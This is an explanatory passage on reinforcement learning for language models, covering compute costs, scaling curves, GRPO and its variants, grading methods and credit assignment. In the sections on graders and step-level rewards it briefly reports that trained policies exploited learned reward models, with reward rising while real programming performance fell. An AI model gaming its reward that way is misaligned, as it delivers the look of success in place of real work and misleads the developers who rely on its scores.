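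In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning cuts the information a model can learn from an hour of training by a factor of between a thousand and a million. He argued that this inefficiency gets worse as developers train on longer tasks, because the model has to do more work for each grade.

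Over a whole run, 100 million rollouts would convey 12.5 megabytes if each conveyed a full bit, while Beam's pretraining text, at one bit per token, would convey about 3 terabytes. Partial credit narrows this gap only modestly, since a score with 11 possible values can convey at most 3.5 bits. Rewarding individual steps helps more, if a grader can judge them. Beam's reward also included a penalty for length, but this adds no information about the task because the rollout's length is already known.

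The usual reply is that some bits are more useful than others. A web page about a cricket match gives the model thousands of bits, but most of them are about names, scores and word choice. From one grade, the model may learn that checking a calculation by a second method led to the right answer, which is useful on thousands of other problems. Pretraining has already taught the model many ways to approach a problem, so reinforcement learning only has to identify which of them work. Choosing one option out of a thousand takes only about 10 bits, however much information it took to learn the options.

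DeepSeek's R1 supports this reply, since reinforcement learning greatly improved its reasoning using only about 5 per cent as many processor-hours as its pretraining. But a model can't learn the contents of a library from twelve megabytes of grades, however useful each bit is, which is one reason developers still rely on pretraining for knowledge. The reply also doesn't help with very hard problems, which yield hardly any informative grades.

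The sparse signal is also hard to interpret. A next-token target applies to one position in the text, whereas a single grade applies to all 9,839 tokens of a rollout. The basic policy gradient gives every token the same weight, including those in any wrong turns of a successful attempt. Working out which parts deserve the credit is called credit assignment. The trainer can generate more rollouts and average over them so that the effects of useless steps cancel out.

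### Where the computing time goes

In pretraining, the text already exists, so the network can process all the tokens of a passage in parallel. In reinforcement learning, the model has to write each rollout one token at a time. For each new token, the processor has to read the network's weights from memory again, and it spends much of its time waiting for them. Generating many rollouts together lets them share each read, but doesn't eliminate the waiting. Zhou and colleagues describe generation as limited by memory and the weight updates as limited by arithmetic.

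They report that a reinforcement learning step often takes minutes and sometimes more than an hour, compared with several seconds for a step of other language-model training. Variation in rollout length adds to the delay. In their mathematics workload, the median rollout had 8,388 tokens, a tenth had more than 18,500, and the longest had about 32,000. If the trainer waits for a whole batch, most processors sit idle while the longest rollouts finish.

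Agent tasks vary even more in how long they take. Beam's median rollout took about 12 minutes, but roughly 2 per cent took over an hour, and about one training step in five included a rollout that took more than six hours. Reflection AI let training continue without waiting for slow rollouts, but still needed 3.9 to 5.4 processors generating text for each one updating the weights. This means only 16 to 20 per cent of the processors were doing the training itself.

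This is the main reason reinforcement learning now takes so many processor-hours. Lambert put the ratio of reinforcement learning to pretraining at about 0.05 for R1, more than 1.7 for Beam and roughly 4 for Inkling 2 Small.

His figure of more than 1.7 for Beam assumed only that pretraining took less than four weeks. Reflection AI says it took 21.9 days, or 3.2 million processor-hours, compared with about 7.1 million for reinforcement learning, which gives a ratio of about 2.2. Excluding the 1.7 days when the company used the cluster for other purposes raises the ratio to nearly 2.4.

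Lambert's figure of roughly 4 for Inkling 2 Small is much less certain because it assumes that pretraining used 1,500 processors. His calculation compares nine days of reinforcement learning on 2,048 processors with just under three days of pretraining. If pretraining also used 2,048 processors, the ratio would be about 3, and with 6,000 it would be about 1. A high ratio is plausible, since Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) credits the model's progress partly to more efficient pretraining and "a large, unified RL run".

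Lambert also reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing is divided. Pretraining's share falls from 67 per cent at the start of 2024 to 7 per cent at the end of 2026, while the share for post-training, including reinforcement learning, rises from 5 to 55 per cent. The later quarters are projections. These shares cover all computing at both companies, including experiments, so they can't be compared directly with the ratios for single models.

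Processor-hours also overstate reinforcement learning's share of the arithmetic. A model with N active parameters needs about 2N operations to generate a token and about 6N to train on it. When a model trains on a token it generated, generation therefore accounts for about a quarter of the arithmetic for that token, even though generation occupied more than three quarters of Beam's processors.

A rough estimate shows how much difference this could make. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters, so pretraining it on 23.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. When Reflection AI trained Beam on 32,000-token texts in the middle stage, the processors updating the weights ran at 13.7 per cent of their peak speed. If they ran at the same speed during reinforcement learning, they would have done 1.2 to 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Adding a third for generation brings the total to 1.6 to 2.1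 × 10²⁴.

By this estimate, reinforcement learning used about half to two thirds as much arithmetic as pretraining, but more than twice as many processor-hours. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed speed and leaves out the computation for reprocessing long conversations after each tool call, which was substantial in Beam's run. It still suggests that pretraining may have used more arithmetic, even for a model whose developer describes its reinforcement learning as among the largest at any open laboratory.

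### Power laws and ceilings

Developers predict the results of pretraining from smaller runs. For Beam, Reflection AI fitted the curve

L(C) = a · C^b + c

where L is the next-token loss on text held back from training, C is compute, b is negative and c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. This is a power law, so each doubling of compute removes the same fraction of the remaining distance to c. The company trained models with 0.3 to about 6 billion active parameters before the final one with 23.4 billion. If tokens increase in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, and the last jump is about fifteenfold. Beam's base model matched the prediction.

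Once reinforcement learning begins, the loss is no longer a good measure of progress. During Beam's run, the average −log p of the tokens it sampled rose from 0.37 to 0.50, while its benchmark scores improved. Tokens became slightly less predictable in the reasoning and much less predictable in the final answers. Researchers therefore plot the success rate on held-out problems.

Khatri and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), fitted it with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

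R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. Every 100 training steps, they measured success on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. They usually left roughly the first 1,500 processor-hours out of the fits. They found the sigmoid much more stable than a power law.

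Take an invented run with R₀ = 0.30, A = 0.70, B = 1 and C_mid = 10,000 processor-hours:

| Processor-hours | Success rate | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 43.3% | 5.3 points |
| 10,000 | 50.0% | 6.7 points |
| 20,000 | 56.7% | 6.7 points |
| 40,000 | 62.0% | 5.3 points |
| 80,000 | 65.6% | 3.6 points |
| 160,000 | 67.6% | 2.1 points |

With sixteen times the compute of the midpoint, the model gets within 2.4 points of its 70 per cent ceiling, which no amount of compute can take it past. To score higher, a developer has to change the model, the tasks or the training method. Some changes raise the ceiling A, while others only make the model approach it faster. A method that looks better in a short run may therefore end up worse in a long one, which is why Khatri and colleagues fit the ceiling and the speed of approach separately.

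According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 processor-hours in their experiments. Model size made the most difference. With a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, a large model with many specialised subnetworks outperformed an 8-billion-parameter model.

The sigmoid for reinforcement learning and the power law for pretraining have similar shapes at high compute. Both approach a limit, which is A for the sigmoid and c for the pretraining law. When C is much larger than C_mid, the sigmoid's remaining distance to A is approximately (A − R₀) · (C_mid / C)^B, which is also a power law. The two curves differ mainly at the start, where reinforcement learning improves slowly.

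The policy gradient gives a reason for the slow start. Suppose the model has only two ways to approach a problem, one that always works and one that never does, and uses the first with probability p. The gradient is p(1 − p) on the logit of the good approach and −p(1 − p) on the other logit. With small training steps of constant size, p rises at a rate proportional to p²(1 − p)², which is more than 600 times as fast at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.01. As p approaches 1, the failure rate falls in inverse proportion to the number of steps, which matches a sigmoid with B = 1. Real runs combine many problems of different difficulty, so their curves are less abrupt.

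*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) develops a theory of this kind, in which training shifts the model between strategies. It also compares the sigmoid with a simpler law used in several 2026 papers:

R(C) = R₀ + B_lin · log(C / C_ref)

where C_ref is a reference amount of compute and B_lin is the slope. This is the pattern in OpenAI's charts for o1, where every doubling added a similar number of points. It can't continue indefinitely, but the middle rows of the table show why it can hold for a while. The paper found that both laws fitted its data almost perfectly, explaining over 99 per cent of the variation on average. The plateau usually appears so late that most runs with limited compute never reach it.

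A good fit is therefore weak evidence of where the ceiling is, or even of whether the run is approaching one. In the same experiments, extrapolation up to twice the compute was highly reliable for mathematics and average scores, but less so for coding and planning. That is a much shorter range than the fifteenfold jump in Beam's pretraining.

Reflection AI reports that Beam kept improving during training with "no sign of a plateau". On DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, it solved 35 per cent of tasks four fifths of the way through the run and 41 per cent at the end. But the company changed the mix of training tasks five times and added harder software tasks shortly before the end. Each change may have raised the level at which Beam would stop improving, so these results don't show that it would have kept improving on a fixed set of tasks.

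### How the weights change

Reinforcement learning changes the weights less than its cost would suggest. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, subtracted each weight matrix before training from the same matrix afterwards. They then split the difference, ΔW, into simple components with a standard method called singular value decomposition:

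ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component is the product of a column vector u and a row vector vᵀ, multiplied by a strength σ, and the components are ordered from strongest to weakest. Each has rank 1, meaning that all its columns are multiples of u. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, describing one component takes about 10,000 numbers, while the full difference has 25 million.

For each weight matrix, Cai and colleagues kept only the first component of the change made by training, scaled it up to the size of the full change and added it to the original weights. The resulting models recovered an average of 99.17 per cent of the fully trained models' performance. The 2026 conference version of the paper covers 13 models and 10 training algorithms.

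They describe this as recovering over 99 per cent of the gain from training, but they actually measure the reduced model's accuracy as a share of the fully trained model's accuracy. If training raised accuracy from 50 to 60 per cent and the reduced model scored 59.5, it would have 99.2 per cent of the fully trained model's accuracy but only 95 per cent of the gain. The reduced models still kept most of the gain.

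The "one direction" is specific to each matrix, so the network as a whole changes in many ways at once. Several of the other strong components also improved reasoning when Cai and colleagues tested them separately, though the first was the most useful.

The direction also changed steadily enough to predict. By extrapolating from early checkpoints, Cai and colleagues could stop training early and keep more than 96 per cent of the final performance, with a speed-up of up to 2.5 times. This is consistent with success rates being hard to extrapolate, because predicting the direction is a different task. Even a 2.5-times speed-up only requires extrapolating by another 1.5 times the length of the run, which is close to the range in which success rates are predictable.

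Supervised fine-tuning and distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, did not have the same property. They needed many more components, and their total changes to the weights were 10 to 100 times larger. Reinforcement learning plausibly needs smaller changes because a grade conveys little information and the model's own text is already probable. However, the size of a change also depends on the learning rate, the amount of data and the length of training, which commonly differ between these methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

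### Why the model forgets less

Training a network on a new task often damages its other abilities. Cai and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may do less of this damage because its weight changes have a simple structure, but they did not test the connection. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal argued instead that forgetting depends on how far the model's outputs on the new task have moved from those of the original model, and that on-policy training tends to find a solution that keeps them close.

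The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. In one direction, it is the average of log(q(u) / π(u)) over rollouts u from the new policy q, where π is the original policy. Many different policies can solve a task perfectly. The closest one by this measure keeps the original model's successful rollouts in their original proportions and drops the rest. Its distance from the original policy is log(1/p), where p is the original success rate.

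In the earlier example with three thoughts, the original model's success rate was 0.26, so the closest policy that always succeeds is at a distance of 1.35 from it. That policy still uses all three thoughts, in 27, 38 and 35 per cent of cases. If a developer instead fine-tunes the model on worked solutions that all use thought C and end in the right answer, copying them perfectly moves it a distance of 2.41, because the original model produced such rollouts only 9 per cent of the time. Both policies always succeed, but the second has changed much more than the task required.

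If a developer samples from a model and trains it to imitate only its correct rollouts, the model moves towards the successful policy closest to the one it started with. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training with pass/fail rewards also ends at the closest successful policy the network can represent. Supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards the distribution of its training texts, which may be far from the starting policy.

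The study tested this on a language model learning mathematics, science questions and tool use, and on a robot-control model. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved the models' other abilities better than supervised fine-tuning did. To find out why, the study compared methods that differed in whether they used the model's own samples and whether they penalised wrong answers. The better preservation came from using the model's own samples.

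Shenfeld and colleagues used a small image-classification experiment to separate the effect of the training method from the effect of how far training moves a model from its existing outputs. The network had to show whether a digit was even or odd, and any digit of the right parity counted as a correct label, so there were many ways to label the images perfectly. When they chose the correct labels closest to the network's existing outputs, supervised training on them caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Developers can therefore reduce forgetting without a reward if they can find training texts close to what the model already produces. For long chains of thought, the easiest way to get such texts is to sample them from the model.

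Beam's run is consistent with this at a much larger scale. Reflection AI trained Beam only on mathematics, science and competitive programming for about a quarter of the run, and its software-engineering scores held steady. It trained only on software engineering for the next eighth of the run, and its scores in the other subjects did not fall. Its score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 before it had trained on any search tasks. Without a matching supervised run, we can't tell how much of the stability came from on-policy training.

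## Reinforcement learning on checked answers

Developers train most inference-scaled models by repeating one short cycle thousands of times. A well-documented case is R1-Zero, a research model that DeepSeek trained while developing R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes each step of that run as follows.

1. The trainer chose 32 questions with checkable answers.
2. The model wrote 16 rollouts for each question, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per rollout.
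3. The grader scored all 512 rollouts.
4. The trainer compared each rollout's reward with the rewards of the other rollouts on the same question. The result is the rollout's advantage, which is positive if it did better than average.
5. The trainer changed the weights to make rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

DeepSeek repeated this cycle for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts. The cycle also works on a small scale. Manning's textbook chapter *Training reasoning models with reinforcement learning* implements it from scratch with 12,000 training problems, and reports that even short runs can raise accuracy on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems from 15 to 47 per cent.

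### Three update rules

The main algorithms differ in how they estimate advantages and how they keep each update from going too far, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning*. The simplest is REINFORCE with a baseline b. For N rollouts u₁ … u_N on prompt x, it estimates the gradient as

(1/N) · Σ (R(uᵢ) − b) · ∇log π(uᵢ | x)

where the bracket is the advantage. This estimate is correct only if the current model wrote the rollouts. But sampling is slow, so developers like to make several updates from each batch of text. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, split them into 16 batches of 512 and made one update with each. By the last batch, the model was 15 updates newer than the copy that had written the text.

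Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, allows for this with a ratio. For token t of a rollout,

r_t = π(token t | text before it) / π_old(token t | text before it)

where π_old is the copy that wrote the text. The quantity to maximise for that token is

min( r_t · A_t , clip(r_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t )

Here A_t is the token's advantage, and "clip" replaces a ratio outside the two limits with the nearer limit. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the old copy gave a token a probability of 0.10. If the advantage is positive, the token stops contributing to the update once its probability rises above 0.12, because the objective is flat beyond that point; if the advantage is negative, it stops contributing once its probability falls below 0.08. Because the objective takes the minimum, clipping only blocks further movement in the direction the advantage favors.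 For example, if other updates have lowered the probability of a token with a positive advantage to 0.05, training can still raise it.

PPO gets its advantages from a value model, a second network that predicts the final reward from an unfinished rollout. This network is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. DeepSeek's Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from 2024, keeps the clipped ratio but replaces the value model with a comparison inside the group:

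Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token in rollout i gets the same advantage Aᵢ. In a group of eight rollouts with two correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

| Correct out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
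|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

When all eight rollouts are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the group teaches the model nothing. (The standard deviation is zero too, so the software adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by it.)

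GRPO normally also subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model:

penalty = β · [ π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1 ]

The bracket is zero when the two models give the text the same probability and positive otherwise. DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's changes without keeping it close to where it started. PPO implementations usually subtract a similar penalty from the reward at every token. DeepSeek argues that this can discourage long chains of thought, because the total penalty grows with the response's length.

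### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek started R1-Zero from its base model V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. It skipped supervised fine-tuning because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. The prompt only required the model to put its reasoning and its answer between separate markers. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to proper use of the markers. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for this run because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training.

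During training, single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the majority answer across several attempts raised it to 86.7 per cent. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55 to 90 per cent. The run used 512 processors for a little over eight days.

The responses also grew steadily longer, although the reward did not depend on length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. DeepSeek presents this as the model learning to reflect on its own. However, the company doubled the maximum rollout length at step 8,200, and reports that both accuracy and length jumped at that point. Some of the late change may therefore come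 from the new limit.

The base model had also already seen a lot of reasoning. DeepSeek acknowledges that its pretraining text included many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. As a check, it ran about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out a month before o1. That model reached 22.3 per cent on AIME, compared with 7.9 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. So reinforcement learning can help a model that has never seen o1-style reasoning, though the result was far below R1-Zero's. Earlier attempts with another 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter one had failed. As their responses got longer, the models repeated themselves instead of reasoning better.

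R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. It was also poor at general writing and at following instructions about format. To make R1, DeepSeek went through four stages:

1. It fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of readable, conversational chains of thought, which gave a model called Dev1.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with an extra reward equal to the share of the chain of thought written in the right language (Dev2).
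3. It fine-tuned on about 600,000 successful reasoning samples and 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation (Dev3).
4. It ran another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks, and used learned models of human preference as graders in the last 400 (R1).

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the peer-reviewed version of the paper, give scores after each stage:

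| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general helpfulness) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

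The small set of readable examples greatly improved instruction-following but lowered the AIME score by 19 points, most of which the next stage recovered. R1 never matched R1-Zero's score on the Chinese olympiad, so the gains in readability and breadth came with some loss on that test. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* explains that the order of the stages was deliberate, because DeepSeek could add the less reliable preference rewards only after the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust.

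R1 also learned to use more thinking tokens on harder problems. On problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024, it averaged 8,793 thinking tokens, with fewer than 7,000 on easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. It solved 61.8 per cent of the full set, while GPT-4o solved 24.7 per cent with an average of 711 tokens.

### Repairs to GRPO

The original form of GRPO averages over the tokens of each rollout before it averages over the group. If a wrong rollout has an advantage of −0.58, training therefore lowers the probability of each of its tokens with a weight of 0.58/1,000 if it has 1,000 tokens, but only 0.58/10,000 if it has 10,000. Because each token in a long wrong rollout is penalised less, wrong answers tend to become longer. Among correct rollouts, the same division favours short ones, since each of their tokens is reinforced more.

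With large groups, dividing by the standard deviation also has the side effect of multiplying the gradient for a problem with success rate p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 when p is 0.5 and about 10 when p is 0.01 or 0.99. GRPO thus gives extra weight both to problems the model can barely solve and to those it has nearly mastered, whereas MaxRL favours only the hard ones. In Davis and Recht's terms, GRPO maximises a multiple of the arcsine of √p.

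Dr. GRPO, which Zichen Liu and colleagues proposed in March 2025, drops both divisions. In their experiments, this kept wrong answers from growing so long, with no loss of accuracy. The version of GRPO printed in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't divide by length, so it is unclear from that paper whether such a division was partly responsible for R1-Zero's long responses.

DAPO, published the same month by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, raises the upper clipping limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. Under the usual limits, where ε is 0.2, a single round of updates can raise a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.6, but a rare token's only from 0.01 to 0.012. Rare tokens often begin a different approach, so the usual limits make the model's attempts more and more alike. DAPO also discards groups with identical grades and keeps sampling until the batch is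 full of groups whose grades differ. This requires extra rollouts but makes the size of each update more consistent. Trained with DAPO, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 50 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 47 per cent after DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek had loosened clipping far more than DAPO did. In the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, it set ε to 10, which let a token's probability rise elevenfold. This also removed the lower limit, since the ratio of new to old probability can't be negative. The company warns that a low ε blocks the gradient for many tokens, while a high one can make training unstable.

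The other two common variants deal with noisy ratios. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks. A small update can switch a token to different subnetworks and change its probability sharply, even if the rollout as a whole is about as likely as before. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which Alibaba's Qwen team introduced in July 2025, therefore uses one ratio for the whole rollout:

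s = [ π(u | x) / π_old(u | x) ]^(1/number of tokens)

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If one token has doubled in probability and another has halved, the two changes cancel and s is 1. GSPO then clips whole rollouts instead of single tokens.

CISPO comes from the Chinese company MiniMax, which used it to train its M1 model in June 2025. MiniMax noticed that PPO-style clipping often silenced the rare words that begin a change of direction, such as "however" and "wait". When PPO clips a token, that token drops out of the update completely. CISPO limits the token's weight instead, and always keeps its gradient:

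update for token t = min(r_t, cap) · A_t · ∇log π(token t | text before it)

Khatri and colleagues compared these methods in scaling experiments and found that GSPO and CISPO both reached clearly higher ceilings than DAPO. They chose CISPO for their final recipe.

The algorithms developers use in 2026 are harder to identify, because the largest closed laboratories rarely publish theirs. In November, *Beyond Sharpening* (Fan, 2026) still described methods such as GRPO as the main way to improve reasoning. That month, a team that included engineers from NVIDIA and AMD used DAPO to test new training software on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In the current version of a textbook chapter, Lambert covers GSPO and CISPO alongside PPO and GRPO, and notes that developers can tune many of these algorithms to suit a given task. Lambert thinks data matters more than the choice of formula, and that the hard part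 of reinforcement learning at the frontier is mostly engineering.

### Where the grades come from

Matching a final answer against a reference takes little compute and is hard to exploit, but a crude matcher may reject 0.5 when the reference is 1/2. Matching also rewards a lucky guess as much as a real solution. R1's training set had 26,000 mathematics problems and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options. If a model picks at random among four options, about 90 per cent of its groups of eight rollouts will include at least one with the right answer, and GRPO will reinforce whatever reasoning came before that answer. If no line of reasoning leads to the right answer more often than another, these updates cancel out over time, but until then they add noise to training.

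Lambert recalls in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* that the team that coined the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" first thought of calling it learning from "ground truth". "Verifiable" was the better word because tests can check a program without a reference answer, and they accept any correct solution, including one that nobody has written before.

Tests can miss mistakes in a program. For contest problems whose official tests were not public, DeepSeek asked an older model to write programs that generate test inputs. DeepSeek then used known correct solutions to remove invalid tests, and kept those that caught known wrong solutions. A program with a new kind of mistake could still pass. Tests on large software projects are also slow, which DeepSeek gave as the reason it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, where R1 improved only modestly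 on V3.

Proof checkers such as Lean are the strictest graders because they verify every step of a formal proof, so a wrong proof has almost no chance of passing. But the problem must first be translated into a formal statement, and if the translation is wrong, a model can get full marks for proving something that doesn't match the original problem. Most mathematics also exists only in ordinary language, which these tools can't check. DeepSeek left ordinary-language proofs out of R1's training because it had no dependable way to grade them.

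For tasks without an objective check, developers use another model as the judge. Judging is easiest when the judge has a reference answer to compare with, and DeepSeek found that this worked well for answers of a phrase or a sentence. For longer answers, many developers now give the judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points. If the criteria are worth 3, 2 and 1 points and a response meets the first and last, its reward is 4/6, or 0.67. A rubric makes the judge more consistent, but the model being trained gets no reward for anything the rubric omits.

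When there is neither a reference nor a rubric, a reward model can learn from comparisons. DeepSeek trained one on 66,000 pairs of responses. V3 had judged each pair four times, with the order of the two responses chosen at random, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner. Policies still learned to exploit the result. In one run the reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming contests fell, which is why R1's last stage used preference rewards for only 400 steps. (Such reward hacking gets fuller treatment later.)

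Test-time reinforcement learning needs no grader at all. The model makes many attempts at an unlabelled problem, and the most common final answer serves as the label:

R(u) = 1 if rollout u ends in the group's most common answer, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a model is right 40 per cent of the time and its mistakes are spread over dozens of different answers. A vote among enough attempts will nearly always pick the right answer, so the reward is accurate even though most attempts are wrong. But if the model is right 35 per cent of the time and gives the same wrong answer 45 per cent of the time, the vote will usually pick that wrong answer, and training will make that answer more common. Once all the attempts agree, every advantage is zero, so further training on the vote can't correct the mistake.

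In *SelectTTRL*, Li, Yue and Gao (2026) try to filter out such problems before training. They use another dataset to find a direction in the model's internal activations that separates correct from incorrect answers. Then they have the model answer each new problem once, and score the problem by how closely the activations align with that direction. A high score suggests that the model can already solve the problem, and a low score suggests that the vote would be unreliable. They train only on the problems in between, which greatly reduced computation and gave equal or better accuracy. The score helps rank problems but can't identify which individual votes are wrong.

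### Which steps deserve the credit

GRPO makes no attempt at credit assignment within a rollout. PPO's value model can do better in principle. If V is the predicted chance of success, the change in V across a step shows how much that step helped. PPO normally combines these changes by a rule called generalised advantage estimation:

A_t = δ_t + λ · δ_{t+1} + λ² · δ_{t+2} + …

where δ_t is the change in V at token t, and the actual reward takes the place of V at the end. The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. Take an invented rollout with four steps that ends in the right answer, and treat each step as one token:

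| Step | V before | V after | Advantage with λ = 0 | Advantage with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses a good method | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Makes an algebra mistake | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Finds and corrects it | 0.2 | 0.9 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| States the answer | 0.9 | 1 (reward) | +0.1 | +0.1 |

Training makes the mistake less likely when λ = 0. With λ = 1, the advantage is the final reward minus V before the step, so the mistake gets some credit for the success that followed. In a GRPO group with a 30 per cent success rate, all four steps would have an advantage of +1.53.

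A low λ requires V to be accurate. With the common setting of 0.95, the final reward has a weight of only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 per cent, in the advantage of a token 100 places from the end. In a rollout of several thousand tokens, nearly all of the signal therefore comes from the value model's estimates. DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on MATH with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did much worse than GRPO when λ was 0.95 but came close to it when λ was 1, where the value model serves only as a baseline. The company argues that the outcome of a long chain of thought is especially hard to predict from the middle, because the model may later revise or reject what it has written.

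VinePPO (2024) estimates V without a second network by having the policy finish the rollout several times from an intermediate point and counting the successes. These estimates are unbiased, but each requires more sampling, which is already the slowest part of training.

A step-level reward model, also called a process reward model, scores each step in a chain of thought. It learns from examples in which people or other models have labelled each step as right or wrong. DeepSeek tried this approach for R1 and gave it up for three reasons. In general reasoning, it is unclear where one step ends and the next begins. Automatic step labels were unreliable, and human labels were too expensive to collect at scale. The policy also inevitably learned to exploit the reward model, which then needed retraining. DeepSeek found these models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but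 not worth the extra computation in large-scale training.

DeepSeek published no figures for these experiments and cautioned that its failures don't prove the approach can't work. Setlur and Kumar's results with step-level rewards, on only 12,000 problems, suggest that it can, at least on a smaller scale. DeepSeek had similar trouble with tree search, which explores many continuations of a partial solution, an idea it took from AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. Text has far more possible continuations at each point than a board game, and the search again depended on a value model that DeepSeek could not train well enough.

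### Rollouts from a slightly different model

All these formulas assume that the rollouts come from a known copy of the model, ideally the current one. Harvard CS 2824, a 2026 course, singles out two reasons why real systems rarely satisfy this. The first is that large runs are asynchronous: they sample and train at the same time, so the trainer uses text from an older copy of the model. *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes runs with a lag of 2 or 8 updates for mathematics and 64 for agent tasks.

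The other reason is numerical. The sampler produces one token at a time, while the trainer processes whole rollouts in batches, so each uses software designed for its own job. The two programs may add the same numbers in different orders, and because computers round the result of every operation, the totals can differ slightly. The programs can therefore give the same token different probabilities even when their weights are identical (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026, *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch*). A run may look on-policy when it isn't, and the discrepancy compounds over long interactions.

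The standard correction is importance sampling. Let μ(u) be the probability that the sampler gave to rollout u, π(u) the current model's probability and f(u) the quantity to average, such as an advantage times ∇log π. Then

Σ μ(u) · [π(u) / μ(u)] · f(u) = Σ π(u) · f(u)

So if the trainer multiplies each rollout's contribution by π/μ, the average comes out as if the current model had written the text. But π/μ for a whole rollout is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the ratio is 1.001 for each of 10,000 tokens, the product is about 22,000, and if it is 0.999, the product is about 0.00005. A few rollouts would then dominate the update. Most trainers instead weight each token by its own ratio, and truncated importance sampling also caps the weights. Both methods introduce some bias but greatly reduce noise. For mixtures of experts, routing replay makes the trainer send each token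 through the same subnetworks that the sampler used.

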